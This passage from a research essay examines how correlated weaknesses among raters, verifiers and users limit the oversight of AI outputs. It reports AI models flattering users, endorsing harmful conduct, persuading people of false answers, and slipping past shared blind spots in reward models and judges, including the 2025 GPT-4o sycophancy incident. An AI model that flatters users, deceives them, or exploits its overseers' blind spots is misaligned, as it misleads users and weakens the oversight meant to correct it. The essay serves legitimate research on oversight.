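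Many of the failures came from one geometrical mistake. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Changing the language or the agent often made no difference. In 81 of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both had failures, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

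Majority voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Ron and colleagues take this as strong evidence for the method, but the 387 depends heavily on one program that failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average for single programs would be about 173. The three-program combinations that failed at all failed about 416 times on average, and never more than 419. Voting therefore removed the failures peculiar to one program, but did almost nothing when two of the three made the same mistake.

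A broader study found a similar limit. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used 12 models to write programs for 224 problems. Combining five programs by majority vote raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%. This was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed, and the figure fell below 30% when all the programs came from the same model. Manual inspection showed that programs with different patterns of failure often contained the same underlying fault.

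### The errors that survive

Errors that have passed one judge are not a representative sample of all errors. In *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, Han (2026) calculates how this affects a series of judges who must all accept an answer. The paper is about AI models that check outputs, but the calculation applies equally to people.

In Han's model, the judges share their weaknesses completely. Each error has a single probability α of fooling any of them, and α varies from error to error. If ᾱ is the average of α, the correlation between two judges' verdicts on an error is:

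ρ = variance of α / (ᾱ(1 − ᾱ))

A correlation of 0 means that all errors are equally deceptive, and a correlation of 1 means that each error fools either everyone or no one. The second judge accepts the following share of the errors that the first one accepted:

ᾱ + ρ(1 − ᾱ)

A judge who accepts 30% of all errors, with ρ = 0.3, thus accepts 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 51% of the errors that a first judge of the same kind accepted. The rate is higher because the first judge has already caught most of the easy errors, even though the second is just as careful. Knight and Leveson suspected that something similar happened in their programs, with compilers and tests catching the unusual mistakes and leaving the common ones.

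The table continues the series under three assumptions: half of all answers are correct, every judge accepts every correct answer, and α follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1.

| Judges who must all accept | Share of remaining errors that the last judge accepts | Wrong answers among those accepted | Wrong answers if verdicts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 23.1% | 23.1% |
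| 2 | 51% | 13.3% | 8.3% |
| 3 | 62% | 8.7% | 2.6% |
| 5 | 74% | 4.7% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 86% | 1.8% | less than 0.001% |

With this moderate correlation, the second judge is still useful, because it catches almost half of the errors that reach it. Someone who assumed the judges were independent would expect it to catch 70%, as the first judge did, and by the fifth judge would underestimate the share of wrong answers by a factor of 20.

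Adding more judges of the same kind cannot remove errors that none of them ever catches. Suppose half of the answers are correct and 10% of the wrong ones are undetectable to these judges. However many of them review the answers, at least 5 wrong answers will be accepted for every 50 correct ones, so at least 9% of the accepted answers will be wrong. Reducing that share further requires a judge who can catch errors the others miss.

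More judges can also make matters worse, because real judges reject some correct answers. In one of Han's examples, judges accept 30% of errors and 67% of correct answers on average. Requiring five judges to agree raises the share of accepted answers that are correct to 79%. With 20 judges, it falls to 62%, because all 20 accept few of the correct answers but still accept the most deceptive errors. Han has tested the theory only on artificial data, so these examples illustrate the mechanism rather than describe any real group of reviewers.

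Majority voting among judges who share a blind spot makes the errors in that blind spot more likely to pass. If each judge has a 30% chance of accepting an error, a majority of three accepts it 22% of the time. If each has a 60% chance, a majority of three accepts it 65% of the time, and a majority of five accepts it 68% of the time. Letting any one of three such judges reject an answer would reduce the error's chance of passing from 60% with one judge to 22%, but it would also reject more correct answers.

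Simulations in *VSTRESS* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) show the same reversal. Five votes raised accuracy from 66% to 77% when each vote was wrong 35% of the time, but lowered it from 36% to 24% when each was wrong 65% of the time. In a separate test, voting had no benefit when all five votes shared their errors.

### Measuring the overlap

Developers can estimate how far two judges share their weaknesses if they know which outputs are wrong. Suppose they collect 1,000 of a model's errors and ask a rater and a live chooser to judge each one separately. Each accepts 300. If their judgements were independent, we would expect both to accept the same 90 errors. If both accept 153, the correlation is (0.153 − 0.3²) / (0.3 × 0.7) = 0.3. Nogueira and colleagues make the same kind of comparison for programs. If one program fails 20 of 100 tests and another fails 30, they should share about six failures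 by chance.

The errors must come from the model in question. Han warns that judges may do well on errors planted by someone else and still miss the ones that this model tends to make. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) measures this contrast in software security. It divides the share of a model's own flaws that a reviewer misses by the share of independently planted flaws that the reviewer misses. A reviewer who misses 50% of the model's own flaws and 20% of the planted ones has a ratio of 2.5, whereas a ratio of 1 would indicate independence.

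Ghanem proposes this measure but reports no results from it. A high ratio is also ambiguous, because a model's own flaws may be harder for anyone to find than planted ones. Comparing several kinds of reviewers on the same flaws would help separate the two explanations. If testers find the flaws easily and code readers do not, the flaws are not hard for every kind of reviewer to find.

After strong preference training, raters may accept nearly every error that remains. Their acceptance rate then hardly varies between errors, so its covariance with the choosers' rate is close to zero even if the two groups share every weakness. Developers should therefore test for shared weaknesses using errors from the model before preference training. They should also measure how often choosers accept the trained model's errors, to find out what risk users face now.

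Wen and colleagues' programming experiment came close to measuring the overlap, but it correlated the training reward with people's verdicts across correct and incorrect programs together. Some of the agreement must have come from correct programs that passed both checks, so the correlation for incorrect programs alone could be higher or lower.

Errors that fool every judge are the hardest to count. In Han's simulations, five verdicts per error could barely distinguish errors that judges always accept from errors they accept 97% of the time, but fifty verdicts could distinguish them. The difference matters because only the errors that judges always accept limit what adding more judges can achieve.

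### Choosing the best of four

A person who picks one of several answers compares them instead of judging each alone. A simple model illustrates how a shared bias affects that comparison. Let T be the true quality of an answer, R the score it gets from the raters, and L the score the live chooser gives it:

R = T + B + e

L = T + cB + f

B is a bias, the amount by which an answer looks better to raters than it is, perhaps because it sounds confident. The number c measures how strongly the chooser shares this bias. The terms e and f are noise, such as lapses of attention. T, B, e and f are independent and normally distributed around zero. T and B each have a variance of 1, e has a variance of 0.1, and f has a variance of 0.5. The raters' noise is smaller than the chooser's because a reward model averages over many judgements, whereas the chooser is one person. The values are invented, but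 the pattern holds generally.

First, suppose the chooser has c = 1 and sees four answers that nobody has selected. The highest of four draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.03 on average. Picking the answer with the highest L therefore raises true quality, on average, by:

1.03 × Cov(T, L) / (standard deviation of L) = 1.03 × 1 / √2.5 = 0.65

This is 0.65 standard deviations of true quality above a random pick, so the chooser is useful despite the bias. Now suppose that all four answers have the same R, because training or an automatic filter has kept only answers that raters like equally well. The same calculation, using the covariance and standard deviation among answers with equal R, gives the last column:

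| Chooser | Gain from four unselected answers | Gain from four answers with equal R |
|---|---|---|
| No bias (c = 0) | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Bias as large as the raters' but independent of it | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| Half as strong as the raters' bias and shared (c = 0.5) | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| Equally strong and shared (c = 1) | 0.65 | 0.06 |
| Stronger and shared (c = 1.5) | 0.53 | −0.22 |

On unselected answers, a chooser who shares the raters' bias does as well as one with an equally strong but independent bias. Among answers that the raters score equally, the chooser with the independent bias gains 0.38, while the one with the shared bias gains almost nothing. A chooser with c = 1.5 does worse than someone who picks at random.

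The reason lies in the covariance between true quality and the chooser's score among answers with equal R. With the variances of T and B both equal to 1, it is:

Cov(T, L given R) = (variance of e + 1 − c) / (2 + variance of e)

If c = 1, the numerator contains only the raters' noise. With a noise variance of 0.1, the covariance is 0.1/2.1, or about 0.05, and without noise it would be zero. When c = 1, the two scores are related by L = R − e + f, so if R is the same for every answer, the chooser prefers answers that the raters underrated by chance. This corrects the raters' noise but not their bias. If c is above 1.1, the covariance is negative, because the chooser's extra liking for B outweighs the correction.

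Psychologists who study selection tests call a closely related effect range restriction. If a university admits students by an entrance test, the test predicts grades less well among those admitted than among all applicants, because the admitted students' scores differ less. An interview that rewards the same qualities as the test also loses much of its predictive value among the admitted students. In the choice model with c = 1, the correlation between the chooser's score and true quality falls from 0.63 among unselected answers to 0.09 among answers with equal R. For the chooser with an independent bias, it falls only to 0.51.

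Preference training removes most of the differences the chooser could see between answers, so the chooser adds less even though their judgement is no worse. A company that tests its reviewers on unselected answers will therefore overestimate how much they can add after this training.

### How far the model holds

Real answers rarely have exactly equal R. In the idealised account of RLHF, normally distributed scores shift upwards during training but stay just as spread out, so the chooser with c = 1 would still gain 0.65 over a random pick from four of the trained model's answers. Filtering, however, narrows the spread. If each of the four is the answer with the highest R out of ten, the gain falls to about 0.35. Training may also narrow the spread if scores approach a maximum or the model begins to give nearly identical answers.

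Much of the remaining gain, however, comes from differences that the raters' score, R, already shows, so it overstates how much new information the chooser adds. A program that picked the unselected answer with the highest R would gain 0.71, more than the chooser's 0.65. In the filtered case it would gain about 0.43. Combining R and L in the best possible way when picking from four unselected answers raises the gain from 0.710 to only 0.713 with c = 1, but to 0.81 if the chooser's bias is independent of the raters'.

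The raters' noise, e, may also be larger than the example assumes, because it includes mistakes that the reward model makes and no person shares, such as giving a high score to unreadable text. If the variance of e is 1 instead of 0.1, the chooser with c = 1 gains 0.32 among answers with equal R. A live chooser can therefore be a good safeguard against faults in the reward model even when they are a poor one against faults in the raters' judgement.

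Users also know things about their own aims that raters do not. Suppose part of an answer's value is its fit to the user's purpose, which has a variance of 0.25 and which only the user can see. The total gain for c = 1 among answers with equal R then rises from 0.06 to 0.33, but 0.28 of the 0.33 comes from better fit and only 0.05 from the quality that raters were trying to judge.

The model also leaves out the option of rejecting every answer. If selection raises R by 2 points, true quality rises by about 0.95 on average, and so does the bias. A chooser with c = 1 sees an improvement of 1.9 points, twice the real improvement. Although the answers are better, the chooser has even less reason to reject the ones that are still wrong.

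The most important assumption is that the biases overlap completely. If the chooser's bias is as strong as the raters' but only partly the same, the gain among answers with equal R is 0.25 when the two biases have a correlation of 0.5, and 0.11 when the correlation is 0.9. Even a chooser who shares much of the raters' bias therefore adds something, and how much depends on how similar the two groups are.

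## Whether people who use AI share the raters' weaknesses

How much a user's choice among AI outputs adds depends on how closely the user's biases match the raters'. Few studies appear to have compared these biases directly by having raters and users judge the same wrong outputs. Researchers usually study only one of the two groups, so comparisons must rely on experiments with different questions, models and participants.

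Users could share raters' preferences, such as liking to be agreed with, or their gaps in knowledge. Most of the evidence about liking agreement involves personal advice, and the best evidence about gaps in knowledge involves questions with a correct answer.

### Personal advice and the liking for agreement

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. The first set of prompts contained 3,027 requests for personal advice, paired with human replies that were mostly popular Reddit comments. The second contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The community had blamed the poster in every case, but the models took the poster's side in 51% of them. The third contained 6,560 statements about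 potentially harmful conduct, such as faking a supervisor's signature. The models endorsed the conduct in 47% of the replies that clearly took a position.

The paper's main finding is that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, a figure best read as percentage points. On the requests for advice, people affirmed the user in 39% of the replies that took a clear position. An earlier version of the paper, released by Cheng, Lee and colleagues in 2025 under almost the same title, lists rates from 77% to 94% for the models. These average about 87%, which is 48 points above the human rate and more than twice as high. The 49 may be the average of the results for the three sets of prompts (48, 51 and 47), though the paper reports no human rate for one of them.

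The gap also depends on which replies count. Most replies to the requests for advice took no clear position, and Cheng and colleagues excluded them. If they are included, models explicitly affirmed the user in about 25% of replies and people in about 12%, as calculated from the figures in the earlier version. Models openly disapproved in 3% of replies and people in 19%, so much of the gap comes from models rarely telling users they are wrong. The tests took place between March and August 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

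Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to test whether frequent affirmation from AI misleads users. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes that Reddit users had judged to be the poster's fault. Some read a reply that took their side, and others read one that blamed them. The supportive replies came from GPT-4o, a widely used model, and were wrong by the Reddit community's standard. In the third experiment, people discussed a past conflict of their own with a model instructed either to approve or to disapprove of what they had done.

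The table shows how the supportive replies changed people's answers on seven-point scales, compared with the disapproving ones:

| Setting | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, neutral or friendly style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own past dispute, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

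In the first experiment, the average belief rose from about 3.3 to 5.3, crossing the midpoint of the scale. Participants also rated the supportive replies 9–15% higher in quality. In the first and third experiments, they reported 6–9% more trust in the model and were 13% more willing to use it again. Participants who believed a reply came from an AI trusted it less than those who believed a person had written it, but it influenced them just as much.

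Few participants seem to have recognised the supportive replies as one-sided. In written comments, 7% of those who received supportive replies called the AI objective or unbiased, compared with 8% of those who received disapproving ones. This is weak evidence, because most participants didn't mention objectivity.

These results show that users like agreement, but not how much they like it compared with balanced advice. The experiments had no neutral condition because people often took neutral replies as approval. The disapproving model in the live chat had instructions to treat the user's conduct as unjustified and morally unacceptable, so some of the preference for agreement may be a dislike of being condemned. The conflicts in the live chat were also deliberately ambiguous, and some participants may have been in the right. Finally, each person saw only one kind of reply, whereas raters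 and people choosing among several answers can compare replies.

### Judging one's own dispute and judging someone else's

The people who blamed the Reddit posters were outsiders to the disputes. A paid rater reading a stranger's conversation is also an outsider, so may be harder to flatter than the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' measurements fit this explanation, since people voting on answers to their own prompts favoured agreement with mistaken moral claims far more than crowdworkers and other annotators did.

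Users and paid raters may therefore differ considerably in how they judge sycophancy, and the raters are stricter. This makes paid raters more useful for filtering it out, but gives little reason to rely on users to catch what the raters miss.

The difference may shrink when raters judge a reply instead of the dispute. A rater often reads only the user's side and then a well-written answer that accepts it. In the experiments with imagined disputes, people with no personal stake still rated the supportive reply more highly, though they had been asked to imagine being the poster. Asking half the participants to judge the same replies as outsiders would show how much of the preference comes from taking the poster's perspective.

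### Questions that neither group can answer

A wrong explanation can convince a person who doesn't know the answer, even if it doesn't flatter them. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this. Each participant first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. People found these hard, and got about half of them right in the first two experiments.

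They then discussed five of the questions, for up to five minutes each, with an AI assistant that had instructions to argue for a particular answer. On the first four questions, the assistant was always right, right half the time or always wrong. On the fifth it always disagreed with the participant, and Jones and colleagues recorded how often the participant came round to its answer:

| Experiment | Fifth question | Told the correct answer each time? | Assistant had always been right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
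|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One the participant was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | One the participant was unsure about | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | One the participant was surest of and had right | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | One the participant was surest of and had right | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 | One the participant was fairly sure about | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

The third experiment is the most informative about undetected errors, because on the fifth question the assistant always argued for a wrong answer. In the other experiments it argued for a mix of right and wrong answers, so some of the people it persuaded changed their minds for the better. Participants in the third experiment began with an average confidence of 95% in their correct answer. Those who had learned the correct answer after each earlier conversation still switched to the wrong answer 67% of the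 time if the assistant had been reliable until then, and 21% of the time if it had been consistently wrong.

Participants who received no such ground-truth feedback accepted the error 38% of the time from the reliable assistant and 48% of the time from the one that had already made four mistakes. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, so the second assistant was not necessarily more persuasive, but its earlier mistakes did not make people measurably more careful.

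Feedback made people much less likely to follow a bad assistant, but more likely to follow a good one when it was wrong (67% compared with 38%). Users of a model that is usually right have good reason to trust it, and may then miss its occasional errors.

The assistant's explanations accounted for much of its persuasive effect. In the third experiment, participants who received only a one-line message stating the supposedly correct answer accepted the wrong answer 17% of the time on average, compared with 42% for those who had a conversation. A model's explanations can therefore make users worse at judging its answers, at least if they cannot check the explanations.

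Jones and colleagues also compared true and false answers across all four experiments, using only conversations in which the assistant's record did not reveal which was which. When the assistant disagreed with the participant, the participant sided with it 81% of the time if it was right and 71% of the time if it was wrong. The difference depended heavily on how sure the participant had been. At 50% confidence, a true answer had an advantage of only about one percentage point, so the participant's verdict was almost useless for telling whether the assistant was right. At 90% confidence, the advantage was about 17 points.

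The experiments did not involve raters, but they suggest why raters and users might share this weakness. Raters and users without specialist training often lack the same knowledge. In the test of common misconceptions by Sharma, Tong and colleagues, crowdworkers had a similar problem when two convincing answers disagreed. If a company recruits general raters for a subject that most users don't understand, the two groups will probably accept many of the same errors.

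The percentages themselves should not be applied to ordinary AI use. The assistants, GPT-4.5 and in the last experiment GPT-5, were told to persuade people and allowed to give false information. An ordinary assistant does not usually set out to defend a wrong answer, and may express doubt or contradict itself. Participants also could not look anything up. The first three experiments used psychology undergraduates at one university. The fourth recruited paid participants online, who are probably more like the crowdworkers who rate models.

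Even these assistants could not make every error convincing. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half as large as on day 10. The correct answer is day 9. When GPT-4.5 had to argue for day 5, it gave up 54% of the time. Users and raters are unlikely to share a blind spot for a mistake this hard to defend.

### When the same kind of judge trained and tested a model

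OpenAI relied on users' approval twice for the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, once in the training reward and again in the trial before release. Such trials, known as A/B tests, use the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A flaw that users reward in training is unlikely to lower their ratings in a test, though the test could still have revealed faults that users dislike, such as slow or confusing answers.

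OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, but none that it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. The expert testers were experienced model designers who knew the company's written guidelines for how its models should behave. Some were concerned about the change in tone and style, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI therefore had only these vague concerns to weigh against good scores and satisfied users. It released the update and later said that decision was wrong.

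Users' live preferences and part of the training signal thus erred in the same direction. Whatever caused the model's flaw, the company gained confidence in the model by adding users' approval as a final check, though that approval was poorly suited to detect the flaw.

Public reaction then helped expose the fault. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes complaints from users and an example reported by Bloomberg, in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger and got them. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) wrote on 30 April that several journalists had already been in touch about the story. OpenAI had finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. It monitored early use and feedback, and by Sunday it had recognised the problem and changed the model's instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version.

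Scale may partly explain why users both approved of the update and exposed its flaws, since a small test can miss problems that become obvious when millions of people use a model. Averages can also hide strong objections from a minority. And the people who complained publicly had often compared many replies, deliberately tested the model or read conversations that others had posted, rather than rated a reply to their own question. Exaggerated praise is easier to recognise when it is addressed to someone else.

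In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. This suggests that when people judge a reply matters, as well as who judges it. A user who enjoys one flattering reply may find the twentieth irritating or realise that the first was bad advice. The public reaction protected later users but came too late for anyone who had already acted on the model's encouragement.

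### Ratings in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. Claude models classified the conversations for *disempowerment potential*, meaning the risk that a conversation could distort the user's beliefs, replace their moral judgements or lead them to act against their own values. The classification used an automated system designed to protect users' privacy.

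Severe cases were rare. The most common type, distorted beliefs, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software development. These figures estimate risk and do not count actual harm. The classifier was within one level of human labels more than 95% of the time, but that is a loose standard because the scale has only four levels.

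Beliefs became distorted in a way that resembles the behaviour Cheng and colleagues studied. The model usually validated something the user already believed, and less often invented a claim outright. Many of these beliefs were about other people's thoughts or motives, such as whether a partner was manipulative. A rater who reads such a conversation can't check the claim any better than the user can, since both have heard only one side.

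Sharma, McCain and colleagues also examined conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of risk, conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received thumbs-up ratings at a higher rate than the baseline, so users' immediate approval was a poor way to detect this risk. Users may have valued a reply's warmth or practical help rather than the harmful part, and those who give ratings may differ from those who don't.

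The study then tested a preference model (also called a reward model) on artificial prompts. Anthropic had trained the model to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses, but it sometimes preferred the response with more disempowerment potential. Both the users and the model standing in for raters therefore failed to penalise the same broad kind of flaw. This is some of the closest available evidence for a shared blind spot, but the users and the model judged different conversations, and a preference model can make mistakes that no human rater would make.

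Later events sometimes changed users' minds. In about 50 cases, users sent partners, relatives or former partners messages that the AI had drafted or helped write, and many quickly regretted it, often because the messages did not sound like them. In about 50 other cases, users had adopted conspiracy theories or other distorted beliefs, and many appeared to act on them, for example by ending relationships. Most of these users kept their beliefs. A bad message can produce an angry reply within minutes, but someone who believes in a conspiracy may treat every new event as further proof. These data would not include regret that users never mentioned in the conversation, so the number who changed their minds is unknown.

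### Users who can catch more than raters

Knowledge gives some users an advantage. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who started with the correct answer were harder to mislead the more confident they were. Their estimated chance of accepting the assistant's wrong answer fell from 82% at 50% confidence to 60% at 90% confidence, so many who were confident and right still changed their minds. People who started with a wrong answer showed no clear change with confidence, so the benefit came mainly from being right rather than from being stubborn.

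These participants were not professionals, and an expert can often do more than remember the right answer. A structural engineer can recognise that a calculation leaves out a load and explain why that matters. Such knowledge provides the most protection in specialised work that the raters did not understand. If the raters were generalists, the engineer may catch many errors that training left untouched. But if the raters were also engineers, training has probably made the errors that engineers notice less common, and those that remain will be harder for another engineer to find.

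A user who tests an output may have an advantage over raters even without knowing more than they do. In the railway experiment, testers caught far more of the faults in track labels than code readers did. If raters only read a model's code, a user who runs it will probably find different mistakes. But the programmers in Wen and colleagues' experiment could also run tests, and they still approved many wrong programs because they chose simple inputs like those used in training. Testing helps most when it covers situations that the training reward did not.

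Software development accounts for about 40% of the Claude.ai conversations that Sharma, McCain and colleagues studied, and many of those users can run the code they receive. The researchers found a low rate of disempowerment potential in these conversations, but they did not count software bugs, so the rate doesn't measure how much running the code helps users find errors. The low rate does suggest that results about relationship advice should not be applied to programming, where the errors and the ways of finding them are different.

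Personality seems to matter less. Jones and colleagues found that people who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade. An increase of one standard deviation in this trait, roughly the gap between an average person and someone in the top sixth, lowered the assistant's success rate by about four percentage points. Cheng and colleagues found no personal trait that consistently protected people from being influenced by supportive replies, although participants with more positive attitudes to AI were more easily influenced in one experiment. A company that wants its users to catch more errors will therefore probably gain more by giving them information or tests that the raters did not have than by looking for sceptical people.

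## What lets a chooser catch errors that raters missed

Maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a software project, reject many AI-written patches that pass the project's automated tests. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects, counts a patch as correct if it passes the tests for its problem. Four maintainers of three of these projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed, without being told where the patches came from. The same maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written patches that their projects had merged. Even after an adjustment for this inconsistency, they rejected roughly half of the AI-written patches that had passed.

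Maintainers' judgments differ from test results because a test runs the code in a few situations and compares the results with the expected ones, whereas a maintainer reads the code and knows the rest of the project. Some of the rejected patches did not fix the problem or broke something else. Others worked but fell short of the project's standards, so not every rejection revealed an error that the tests had missed.

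Tests can also be too strict. According to OpenAI, developers often write such tests to confirm one particular change, so the tests may reject other valid solutions. That was rare in this sample, where the maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 problems and found a valid patch for only one of them.

The patches came from models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and each model had one attempt. Newer models that can revise their work may do better. Few users know a codebase as well as its maintainers do, but there are other ways to make a chooser's errors differ from the raters'.

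### Judging after the consequences

A rater who scores advice before anyone acts on it has to predict how things will turn out, and persuasive advice can distort that prediction. Liang and colleagues try to prevent this with reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). After the assistant talks with a customer, a language model simulates what the customer does and what happens next, such as whether the television they bought has the resolution they needed. The evaluator gives feedback only after this simulation. The simulated outcome may be wrong, but it does not depend on what the assistant told the customer, so the assistant gains nothing by exaggerating.

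Liang and colleagues tested this on 200 people, who shopped with one of two versions of a Llama 3 model. Evaluators had judged one version right after each conversation and the other after a simulated outcome. In the table, a decision scores −1 if the customer buys a product that doesn't meet their need, 0 if they buy nothing, and up to 1 if they buy a suitable product. The closer its price is to that of the cheapest suitable product, the higher the score.

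| | Model trained on immediate feedback | Model trained on feedback after outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating just after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Customers gave both models almost the same immediate rating, so they could not have picked the better adviser from the conversation alone. But with the hindsight-trained model, customers who gave higher immediate ratings also tended to make better decisions, while ratings of the other model had no significant relationship with decisions. Changing how raters judge can therefore make live choosers' first impressions more useful, even if the choosers judge as they did before.

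The evidence has two limits. A language model gave all the training feedback, so nobody has shown that human raters would give equally good feedback after reading a simulated outcome. Shopping is also an easy case, because a product either has the required feature or lacks it. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture long chains of cause and effect. For advice about a marriage, the simulated outcome would be little more than the model's opinion.

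A user can get much the same benefit by making the choice reversible. Someone who can return a product or try a patch on a copy of the code learns how the choice turned out, which a rater reading the answer never knew. This protects less against rare errors, since Jones and colleagues found that feedback also made people more willing to follow a usually reliable assistant when it was wrong.

### Experts, and how far they agree

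An expert can recognise errors that general raters miss, but experts in the same field may look for different things. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three psychiatrists to score 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health problems. After practising for 90 minutes with a shared scoring guide, the psychiatrists scored eight qualities of each response from 1 to 5, without knowing which of four models had written it.

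The main measure of agreement was the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if all experts give each response the same score and close to 0 if their scores depend little on which response they are rating. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight qualities, and researchers usually treat anything below 0.40 as poor. The psychiatrists disagreed most about responses on hallucinations, suicide and self-harm, and least about those on attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder.

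Interviews suggested that much of the disagreement came from different views of good care. One psychiatrist asked first whether a response could hurt someone. Another worried that a safe but cold response would drive the user away. The third emphasised cultural context and gave high marks for boundaries only when a response reminded the user that it came from an AI, not a professional. This psychiatrist gave 92% of responses a 2 for boundaries.

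These figures probably overstate how often the three would disagree about which of two responses is better. The intraclass correlation counts a constant difference in strictness as disagreement, even though a psychiatrist who scores everything a point lower than another may rank the responses identically. Jafari and colleagues did not ask for direct comparisons. Still, experts with different priorities will sometimes prefer different responses, and averaging their scores can produce a standard that none of them holds.

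Disagreement between experts can help a chooser catch errors that raters missed. If safety-minded psychiatrists trained a model, a psychiatrist who cares about whether patients return may notice faults that the training did not correct. But there is no objective test of which expert was right about a given response, so it is unclear how many of their objections were to actual errors.

Expertise helps most where facts can settle the question, but people are poor judges of whether they have it. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their initial answers, and 45% of those answers were wrong. The questions were unusually hard, but the result suggests that confidence is an unreliable sign of knowledge.

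### Hearing both sides

In a debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Each model can strengthen its case by exposing the other's mistakes, so the person may hear about a flaw they would not have found alone. Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer. To keep the comparison fair, they assign that model the wrong answer half the time.

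In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked human judges hard questions about science-fiction stories that only the AI models could read. A tool showed the judges which quotations were genuine. The judges answered correctly 60% of the time without help, 78% with one model advising them and 88% when models debated.

Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive by generating up to 16 arguments and using another model to pick the most convincing. More persuasive debaters made AI judges more accurate, but more persuasive single advisers made them less accurate. Choosing the most convincing argument helped single advisers more when they defended wrong answers than right ones. In a debate, it helped the side defending the right answer more, perhaps because an opponent could answer the false claims. A user who picks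 the most convincing of four answers from one assistant is closer to the single-adviser case.

The judges in that experiment had a special reason to need help, since they could not see the story. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) notes in its survey of earlier work that debate does not consistently beat answering directly when the judge has the same information as the debaters.

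Two later studies used factual claims about which people often have mistaken beliefs:

| Study | Subject | With a debate | With a single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | COVID-19 | 63.2% → 70.1% correct | 61.4% → 60.0% correct |
| Carro and colleagues | Lesser-known technologies | 41.3% → 57.6% correct | 51.3% → 48.8% correct |

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) provide the firmer result in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, which compared 448 debates with 448 single-adviser sessions, using 68 participants. In 140 of the single-adviser sessions, the adviser argued for a wrong answer against a person who had started with the right one, and the person gave in about half the time. People with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 switched from a correct judgement to an incorrect one in 23% of the single-adviser sessions and 9% of the debates.

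The larger gain in the study by Carro and colleagues is less certain. The people who read debates started ten points behind those with a single adviser, so they had more room to improve, and they finished only nine points ahead. The study's five human experiments had 507 judgements in total, about a hundred each, so a nine-point difference could easily be due to chance.

Carro and colleagues also tested panels of judges. A weighted vote among people raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no form of voting or discussion significantly improved groups of AI judges. When similar judges discussed a question, those in the minority gave way more often when they were right than when they were wrong. Diverse panels showed the reverse. One would expect this if similar judges find the same errors convincing.

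All these comparisons make debate look better than it would in ordinary use, because a real assistant is right far more than half the time. A method that helps people resist bad advice is useful only if people using it also do better than they would by trusting a good adviser. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) write in *Confirmation Bias* that they know of no published test in which human judges using such a method did better than people who were just given a leading model's best answer.

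Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested cooperation as a replacement for debate, using 620 expert-level questions on which exactly one of two AI models was right. The two models look for the source of their disagreement and may change their positions. A weaker AI judge then reads the discussion and answers the question. The judge was right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after a debate.

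That debate score is no better than choosing between the two answers at random, so beating it is weak evidence for the new method. Always choosing the stronger model's answer in each pair would have scored 64.6%, slightly more than the new method. The new method's advantage over debate also disappeared when Jiang and colleagues used more capable judges.

The method also offers almost no protection when the two models agree on a wrong answer. They nearly always reached agreement through discussion, and the judge accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. Before the discussion, their disagreement had at least shown that one of them was wrong. A user who asks two assistants the same question should read both answers before letting either assistant see the other's.

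### When AI help becomes overreliance

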